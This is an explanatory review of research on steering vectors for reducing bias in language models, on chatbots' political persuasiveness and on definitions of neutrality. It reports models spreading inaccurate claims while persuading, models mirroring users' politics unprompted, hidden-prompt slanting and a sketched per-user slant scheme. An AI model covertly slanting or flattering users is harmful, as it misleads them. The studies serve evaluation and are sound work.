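Chand and colleagues compared two forms of ablation against a prompt and against BiasEdit, which trains small networks to edit the model's parameters. They counted a run as a success if the stereotype score fell for the intended group.

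| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| Ablation at the next-to-last layer | 35% |
| Ablation at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt asking for unbiased answers | 45% |
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |

A method that raised or lowered the scores at random would lower about half of them, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. But BiasEdit had an advantage, because its networks were trained on StereoSet items.

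The overall score for the intended group rose significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments, and scores for other groups fell significantly in 31.5% of 480 checks. When the researchers targeted race, for example, the average overall score fell by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 for profession. Both percentages include results from ablation, prompting and editing, so they describe debiasing in general more than steering in particular.

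Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest losses when the researchers targeted something else. They suggest that models link religion closely with race and gender. But the large swings may be mostly noise, because only 78 of the 2,123 items concern religion, compared with 976 for race. Flipping five answers moves the stereotype score by 6.4 points for religion and by half a point for race.

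Ablation's low success rate may partly reflect the choice of layer. Chand and colleagues computed their directions at the last layer and removed them at or near the end of the model, where Kim and colleagues found that political steering barely works. Ablation in the middle layers might reduce stereotypes more, but it might also do more damage. Critics also object to StereoSet's grammar and to some of its stereotypes.

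Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, report a different kind of side effect. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so steering along one of them affects more behaviors.

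This matters because nearly all the models people talk to are fine-tuned. It also means a good overall score can mislead. On StereoSet, a vector could raise the overall score just by making the sentence about dogs less likely, without changing the stereotypes.

### Effects on facts, reasoning and politics

*SteeringSafety* covers more kinds of side effect. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each one, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score it closed:

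effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Steering was less than 20% effective at removing bias. A model that answered 80% of the questions without bias before steering would therefore have answered less than 84% without bias afterwards. The models already did well on these tests, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to remove.

Steering against bias also changed how often Gemma and Qwen made false statements, in ways the researchers couldn't predict. In some cases, making Qwen less likely to guess from stereotypes made it more likely to agree with openly hateful statements.

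Vectors meant to reduce false statements shifted the models' choices between left-wing and right-wing opinions. The shift ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model. An operator who adds a vector to make a model more accurate could therefore give it a political slant without noticing.

Reasoning performance changed by less than 2%, partly because Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's ordinary output too much. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) also found that steering mostly preserved general abilities but weakened a model's resistance to prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

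Steering did more damage in other experiments. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening features linked to refusal made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, worse at reasoning and recalling facts. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals can't explain the drop. Dang's cultural vectors also lowered Gemma's general knowledge score by several points.

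Steering tends to do more damage when it is stronger and when the text is further from the data used to build the vector. Yang and colleagues built mean-difference vectors for general concepts and tested them on a small Gemma model in English, and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors expressed the concepts about equally well in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others. When the model was prompted instead of steered, the loss stayed below 0.02. A debiasing vector that seems harmless in English could therefore make a model noticeably worse in other languages.

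Siu and colleagues tried steering only when it was needed, using the same kind of gate that Outcry uses. The gate reduced the side effects of steering for other purposes, but worked poorly for bias. Prompts that test for bias look much like ordinary requests, so the gate switched the vector on when it shouldn't have. A political topic is easier to recognize than a request that might lead to a stereotype, since a stereotype can turn up in a story, a job reference or a joke.

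### The case for debiasing with a vector

The alternatives to steering have problems too. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that prompts against bias are unreliable because small changes in wording alter their effect, while fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and can make a model forget other things. Supporters of steering can add that a vector needs little computation, can be adjusted and inspected, and is easy to undo.

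In Siddique's experiment, steering vectors reduced stereotyping about race and religion far more than a one-sentence prompt did, although refusals could also receive good ratings.

The claim that steering takes few resources is mostly right. Dubey needed only 140 sentences, and Yang and colleagues found that the simple mean difference keeps much of its effect with only a few training examples. Checking a vector takes far more work than making one. Chand and colleagues ran 64 evaluations on each model to cover four kinds of stereotype and four methods, and a company would have to repeat such checks for every new model because side effects differ so much between models.

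An operator can adjust a steering vector's strength, but has to decide where to stop by watching a test score, and so adopts that test's definition of zero bias. With Nadeem's vectors, the measured reduction in bias peaked at a strength of 1 and declined at higher strengths.

The strongest argument for steering is that it is reversible. An operator who finds a side effect can switch the vector off, so steering is suitable for trials as long as someone checks for side effects.

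Inspection works less well than it sounds, because a feature's label may reveal little about its effect, as Anthropic's gender feature shows. In a technique called SHIFT, a person reads the labels of the features that a classifier uses and removes those related to gender. This made a classifier of short biographies less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to prove much, because removing features for individual words such as "she" might have been enough. Political slant rarely depends on a few such words.

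Features may be more useful for finding bias than for removing it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, concluded that features can help show when a medical model relies inappropriately on a patient's race, but that steering with them did little on realistic tasks. A hospital could use features to identify the problem, try to fix it by changing the prompt or leaving race out of the record where it isn't medically relevant, and then test the model again.

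## Can steered models change people's minds?

A chatbot can shift people's political opinions in a single conversation if its operator tells it to argue for one side. Whether a steering vector would do this as well as a prompt, or better, is still unknown. Worries about political steering often run together three claims that have very different support:

- Talking to a slanted model changes people's opinions. Several experiments on people have found this, mostly with models that had instructions to take a side.
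- Tailoring the conversation to each person makes a model more persuasive. Researchers have tested this on people too, and in the largest study the gain was small.
- Steering vectors make persuasion or tailoring easier. The main experiments on people used prompts or extra training and left the models' activations alone, so they don't test this.

### Models with a hidden slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants knew they were using an AI model, but not that it might have a slant.

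In one task, participants gave their opinion on little-known policies, asked the model about them and then gave their opinion again. Most people used the model like a search engine, and 81% of the opening questions asked what the policy was. On policies that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved members of both parties to the right. The odds of a larger rightward shift were about four times as high as with the neutral model. The liberal model had no extra effect on these policies compared with the neutral model, apparently because the neutral model had already made people more favorable to them.

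In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They made a first budget, discussed it with the model and made a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned toward the other party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
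| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are large shifts for one short conversation. But the policies were obscure and the budget was imaginary, so few participants started with firm views. The researchers measured the shifts right after the conversation, so their results don't show how long the shifts lasted.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's ordinary political lean from deliberate advocacy. In a version of the study updated with 2026 models, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, they talked to a model for three minutes before choosing to support or oppose the proposal. Some models had a hidden prompt telling them to argue for one side. The researchers chose the others, which had no such instruction, because their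 survey answers on the topic leaned liberal or conservative.

Models given no instruction had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers defined in advance as meaningful. Telling a model to argue for a side increased its effect by 10.6 points. The researchers call this "steering", but it was an ordinary prompt. They asked for people's views only once, right after each conversation, so this study can't show how long the effect lasts either.

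Conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favor 60% of the time when the model was told to campaign, but only 50% of the time when it wasn't. This doesn't show that a model's lean is harmless without such an instruction, because the lean in the survey answers may hardly have appeared in the conversations. The experiment didn't test a vector that slants every answer slightly, which could produce a result between these two.

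### Chatbots that openly campaign

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied open campaigning in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted one of them. Science in Poland reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and use facts, and gave it each person's initial preference.

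People who already agreed with the chatbot barely changed their views. Those who disagreed shifted toward its candidate, by about 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with one chatbot and 3.9 with the other. Science in Poland attributes the larger shift to the pro-Harris chatbot, but Science News attributes it to the pro-Trump one. A month later, the effects were weaker but still present. Scientific American reports that the team also ran experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

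A presidential race is a hard test of persuasion because most voters have already heard a lot about both candidates. That may be one reason these shifts look small next to those in Fisher's budgets, although the scales are too different to compare directly.

Studies that compare chatbots with human persuaders have reached different conclusions. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. They measured the gap between AI and human persuaders as

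g = (average effect of AI − average effect of humans) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The overall g was 0.02, which is practically zero. This means that AI and people were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect. The results varied a lot between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so many of the models were old, including GPT-3.

Newer work finds AI more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with either a human or an AI persuader without being told which. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and people who were paid extra for persuading. Even a chatbot that was as persuasive as a good canvasser would matter, because it can hold thousands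 of conversations at once.

### How much does tailoring help?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told 19 models to argue for positions on 707 British political issues. UK adults rated their agreement with a position, talked with a model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

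*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, but an online summary of the paper gives 42,357. The larger number may be a count of responses, and both could be right if many people took part more than once.

A conversation with the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

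The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. The successful method used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations did almost nothing by itself.
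- A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 27% over a prompt that only said to be persuasive, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts based on storytelling or on appeals to the listener's moral values did less well.
- Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training added about 1.6 points.
- Personalization added 0.43 points, or about 5% of the average effect.

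The test of personalization was fairly thorough, but no version added more than one point. In one version, the prompt included the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the others, the training data also covered nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party.

Other studies of tailoring have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated political messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. For each standard deviation more liberal people were, the amount they would give a politician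 with a liberal message, relative to one with a conservative message, was about $2 out of $100 higher.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of personalization. The studies also measure different outcomes. People may call a message persuasive because they already agree with it, even if it didn't change their minds. The results from Hackenburg and Argyle are the better guide to changes in opinion on political issues, and both suggest that tailoring adds little.

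*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that campaigns used to be limited by the work of profiling people and writing a message for each of them, and that language models may remove this limit. That was partly why people worried about tailoring, but tailoring adds little if a generic conversation works almost as well.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models in Hackenburg's study made many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. The table shows the results of prompting the strongest models to use facts and evidence.

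| Model | Accurate claims, facts prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first. The model would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

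False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that took part in the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

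This trade-off may be weakening. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as Hackenburg's models did on average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. But this result comes from one model in one study that wasn't designed to test the trade-off. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the Nature study, Vargiu and Nai write that persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when models are instructed to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia). A chatbot that is accurate for one side and inaccurate for the other would slant a debate even if its average accuracy looked good.

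### From opinions to actions

Changing what people say in a survey doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, who gave 17,950 responses. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

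The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second experiment, it also increased support for the petition, but only by 0.15 standard deviations.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, such as planning when to act or imagining later regret, had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points.

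A likely reason is that the two measures depend on different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who didn't support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Someone who already favors nuclear disarmament has little room to move on an opinion scale, but may never have signed anything. A conversation can give that person the opportunity and encouragement to sign without changing their view. Political scientists call this mobilization rather than persuasion.

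The low correlations are weak evidence for this explanation. They are based on only eight or 15 points, and all eight strategies had similar effects on signing, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. Signing a petition is also a small step, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot could get people to join a strike or vote for another party.

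A left-right vector changes the position a model takes, which may be of little use for getting supporters to act. Outcry, the app with the radicalism slider, serves people who are already activists, so its effect on whether they act is more relevant than its effect on their views. The petition experiments suggest that conversations can push such people to act, but not that a more radical tone would push them further.

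### Has anyone tested steered text on people?

People have rated steered text, but the persuasion studies above didn't measure how it affects readers' political opinions. The closest evidence comes from a study of bargaining. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it played a buyer haggling over items from Craigslist ads. A second model, Mistral 7B, played the seller.

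The vector came from pairs of cooperative and uncooperative sentences. The researchers identified the layers and words where a change most influenced the behavior, and steered only there. Compared with a buyer that had only a prompt, the steered buyer made more indirect requests (37% of replies versus 24%), expressed thanks more often (44% versus 38%) and was blunt less often (19% versus 30%).

The price hardly changed, improving by an average of 0.52% with steering and 0.40% with the prompt, a difference of 12 cents on a $100 item. When the researchers tuned the steering strength on 100 other conversations, stronger steering seemed to produce more deals, with agreement rising from 41% to 78%. But a program counted the agreements by looking for keywords in the seller's reply, so some of the rise may reflect friendlier wording.

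In a separate test of empathy, three people rated steered replies at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.2 for prompted ones, though there were few replies per condition. The steered model could also be warm at the wrong moment. When someone mentioned who they were sledding with, it replied that they had "grown up into such an amazing person". A vector pushes replies toward a tone whether or not it fits, and an odd reply like this could put people on their guard.

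Making the buyer model polite did not change the price it got. Similarly, changing how a model sounds when it discusses politics may have no effect on the person reading it. This is only an analogy, because the seller was another model and no one took part in these conversations as a customer or voter. A direct test would give people unsteered, prompted and steered versions of the same model, with equal slant in the last two, and measure people's opinions, their actions and the accuracy of what they read.

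### What could a vector add?

Without such a test, we can only ask which parts of persuasion a steering vector would make easier. Steering lets an operator slant a model's answers without users knowing, adjust the slant for each user, and do both at low cost.

A steering vector is harder for users to uncover than a prompt, but Fisher and Aldahoul hid their slants with ordinary prompts. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a hidden slant may work partly because people are less vigilant when they think they are getting information than when someone is openly trying to persuade them. If so, hiding the slant makes it more persuasive whichever technique the operator uses.

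Adjusting a slant for each user is where vectors might offer something new, because a program could change the strength automatically. Suppose a probe gives each user's messages a score p, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic, and the vector pushes right when α is positive. The program could set

α = c·p

With a positive c, the model leans toward each user's own party, more strongly for stronger partisans, and with a negative c, it leans toward the other party. A fixed α pushes everyone in the same direction. Hackenburg's study tailored the arguments but kept the position the same, so its small result doesn't rule out a larger effect from adjusting the slant itself. But such a system would need to infer people's politics correctly, and Tam's accurate probe was trained on tweets by members of Congress, who write about politics far more than most users do.

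The ease of steering matters least, because a vector takes minutes to compute, while writing "use facts and evidence" in a prompt takes seconds and is known to work. Hackenburg's method of choosing among replies needed a large set of conversations with people, but it made a small open model highly persuasive without steering.

Steering a model with a vector could make it less persuasive. People's opinions changed most when a model gave them many relevant facts, and a left-right vector doesn't add facts. Strong steering also makes text less fluent, and steered models have produced made-up quotations. An operator could use a mild vector and also prompt the model to give evidence, but would then have to show that the vector contributed to any change in opinion.

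### When the model mirrors the user

Törnberg and Schimmel found that a model may also adapt to a user's politics without being told to. In the formula above, this would be like having a positive c that no one chose.

In Aldahoul's study, the researchers decided which side the model would argue, and participants didn't tell it their position beforehand. Mirroring therefore doesn't explain the results, because a model that merely agreed with people wouldn't have moved them toward a side chosen in advance.

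The experiments suggest that mirroring wouldn't change opinions much in one conversation. In the Nature study, people who talked to a chatbot on their own side barely changed their views. But the scale left them little room to change, and a survey of support can miss other effects, such as greater certainty or less contact with opposing arguments.

A more serious concern is that a model that mirrors its users could make both sides more active without converting anyone, since the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with a petition. No one has tested this directly. The petition chatbots argued for a fixed cause and used deliberate techniques to get signatures, whereas a mirroring model might only agree with its users.

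### Why real effects may be smaller

The main obstacle to changing people's minds with chatbots is probably getting people to talk to them. The participants in these studies were paid, and AISI notes that it is unclear whether people would hold long, fact-filled political conversations voluntarily. Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 points among those who talk to it, but only 2% of voters do. Average support then rises by 0.2 points. If 40% of the effect lasts, the rise after a month is 0.08 points.

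Most participants heard one side and answered questions immediately afterward. In an election, the chatbot would also compete with messages from opponents, friends and the news, and both parties could run chatbots.

A shift of a few percentage points can be large by the standards of politics. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in lower-level races in 2018 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. In their own study, a conversation moved people by 3.5 points on average across all models, with and without instructions. But the study measured support for policies, which is probably easier to change than a vote.

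A slant inside a popular assistant would avoid part of the problem of reaching people, because they would come to it for other reasons. It would have no visible opponent, and repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Aldahoul and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. They found that models without an instruction had no detectable effect, which is a reason for doubt, at least for single conversations. AISI also said in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale.

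### Do warnings and knowledge of AI help?

Knowing about AI offers little protection. In Fisher's study, people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected by the slant. Aldahoul and colleagues found no reliable difference based on people's familiarity with language models, interest in politics or news consumption.

Noticing the slant didn't protect Fisher's participants from being persuaded either. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice it. Those who had the most slanted conversations were probably more likely both to notice the slant and to be persuaded, which could hide a real benefit of noticing.

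Results from randomized experiments are more hopeful. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model was less persuasive when people had first read that it was politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* similarly found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them.

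Disclosure doesn't remove the effect entirely. Participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and some still changed their minds. A disclosure duty would also work only if operators obeyed it, and operators who hide a slant have a reason not to.

Distrusting a model can also leave people with false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison used ChatGPT to bring people closer to the consensus among economists and, according to the journal version, instructed it not to make up evidence. Telling people that the model was biased made it less effective at correcting their mistakes. A politician could use the same accusation to protect a false belief, whether or not the model has a slant.

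## What could "neutral" mean for a language model?

People can't judge whether a charge of political bias is fair without knowing what an unbiased answer would look like. Researchers and companies use at least seven definitions of "neutral", and an answer that meets one can fail another. Steering a model toward neutrality still requires choosing a definition, because a steering vector only pushes the model toward a target that someone has to set.

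### Seven definitions and one question

Suppose that 70% of a country's voters want to abolish the inheritance tax and 30% want to keep it. Among economists, 60% would keep it. Many people who want to abolish the tax believe that most families pay it, but according to tax records, only 4% of estates pay it. This figure doesn't settle whether the tax is right, since someone can object to taxing even one inheritance. A user asks a model whether the country should abolish the tax, and the model has 200 words to answer.

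| Definition of "neutral" | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of a scale | A position halfway between the two, such as halving the tax |
| Equal space | 100 words for each side |
| Space in proportion to support | 140 words for abolishing and 60 for keeping, going by the public, or 80 and 120, going by economists |
| Equal willingness to help | Any of these answers, as long as the model would write an equally good essay for either side on request |
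| Silence | A refusal, or facts about the tax that don't answer the question |
| Accuracy | The 4% figure, stated plainly, although it helps one side |
| Fairness as users rate it | Whichever answer both sides approve of about equally |

The midpoint of a scale depends on which positions are chosen as its ends. If abolishing the tax counts as 1 and keeping it as −1, the average voter is at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so an answer at zero is closer to the minority's position than the average voter is. If a party then proposes doubling the tax, and the scale runs from doubling to abolition, the midpoint becomes keeping the tax as it is, which used to be one end. Anthropic relied on a midpoint when it treated 50% as neutral in its test of a "political neutrality" feature.

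The 4% figure is a problem for equal space. If each side gets 100 words to argue as its supporters would, the answer may repeat a false claim. If the model corrects the claim, only one side's arguments come with a correction.

One solution is to use different standards for different kinds of questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes rules, written by senior experts, that do this for factual questions, loaded questions, "should" questions and requests to argue for one side. Under these rules, treating strong and weak evidence as equal is a failure. A model could therefore give both sides of the tax debate and still correct the false claim. A companion paper, *NewsBench* (2026), uses such rules to decide whether an answer is neutral, and scores which way it leans only if it isn't. Both papers acknowledge that neutrality could be defined in other ways.

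Accuracy needs its own test under any of these definitions, because giving each side the same number of words doesn't correct factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

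### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model is equally willing to help with requests from opposing political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

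| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

A model can get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally good one-sided essays for two opposing positions. Writing such essays is reasonable when users ask for them, but most users send only one of the two prompts, so they never see the balance that the score measures.

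Claude also had an advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini because it ran with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, while they ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results. Gemini still came first, but the prompt could explain part of the five- or six-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.

When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The two AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores helpfulness as well as neutrality, because a model can look unbiased by saying nothing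 of substance.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives similar scores for newer Claude models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because so many models now score near the top, the test is no longer much use for telling which is more even-handed. Anthropic is also working with three outside organizations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

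OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five behaviors as bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, where lower scores mean less bias.

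The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, and liberal ones produced more of it than conservative ones. By this definition, even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity are slightly biased, since they scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. The figure sounds tiny because it is a share of all responses, including recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses dealt with politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI didn't publish the share of political responses that were biased, which is the figure someone who asks about politics would want.

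### What outsiders find

In June 2026, the Washington Post ran a simpler test, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The Post asked models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception among the models tested, giving both sides in 93% of cases.

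OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic replied that Claude usually has more room for context. The word limit probably did make the answers more one-sided, but Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words. The Post's results are also consistent with the high scores in Anthropic's test, because a model can favor the left on open questions and still help conservatives and liberals equally well.

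The Post took its questions from a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, who asked the public to judge the slant of models' answers. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) explains that 10,007 Americans compared anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 topics, making 180,126 evaluations. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Both Republicans and Democrats saw the models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, as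 the second most slanted.

The study's most persuasive result is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a slant toward the Democratic side, because Democrats had no obvious reason to complain of one. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more. But Hall points out that the answers that seem neutral may not be the accurate ones.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had AI models rate encyclopedia articles using an eight-part definition of neutrality that included fair and proportional coverage, even tone and no exaggeration of fringe views. Removing the definition from the prompt left 86.25% of the ratings unchanged, so the models evidently apply a similar definition by default. Researchers who want to use a very different definition should therefore check that their AI judges apply it.

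### The case that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give several reasons why no model can be completely neutral:

- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject.
- The center is a political position too. Someone who wants to halve the inheritance tax disagrees with both sides.
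- Taking no position tends to favor the stronger side.
- Models learn from slanted text and from human raters with opinions of their own. They also choose their words partly by chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still give one-sided answers.

The first three points apply to neutrality in general, so better training can't resolve them. They show that no answer is neutral from every point of view, but some answers could still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and argue that developers should try to approximate it.

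Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully check whether an action was neutral, because the intentions behind it are hidden and its effects are too uncertain to judge in full. Their argument relies on an older philosophical distinction between neutrality of aim, which means not intending to favor a side, and neutrality of effect, which means that no side actually gains. The philosopher John Rawls described neutrality of aim when he wrote that the state should not do anything "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive view of life over another. He considered neutrality of effect impracticable.

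Neutrality of effect is a bad goal for a model that is supposed to inform people. In the tax example, a model that states the 4% figure because it is relevant can be neutral in aim, but the figure will probably help those who want to keep the tax. To be neutral in effect, the model would have to leave out the figure or find something equally persuasive for the other side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call a model that never persuades anyone "pathological", because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. The persuasion experiments support this objection, since people changed their opinions most when a model gave them many facts.

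Neutrality of aim is a sensible goal, but a developer's good intentions don't prevent a slant. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should have no political bias, but its models leaned left in both the Post's test and Westwood's study. An operator who adds a vector labeled "neutral" may also produce a slant without meaning to. Practical tests therefore mostly measure whether a model treats the two sides alike, rather than what its developer intended.

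Fisher and colleagues suggest eight ways to approximate neutrality. Each has a cost:

| Approach | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users don't get useful information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
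| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
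| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users may be confused or misinformed |

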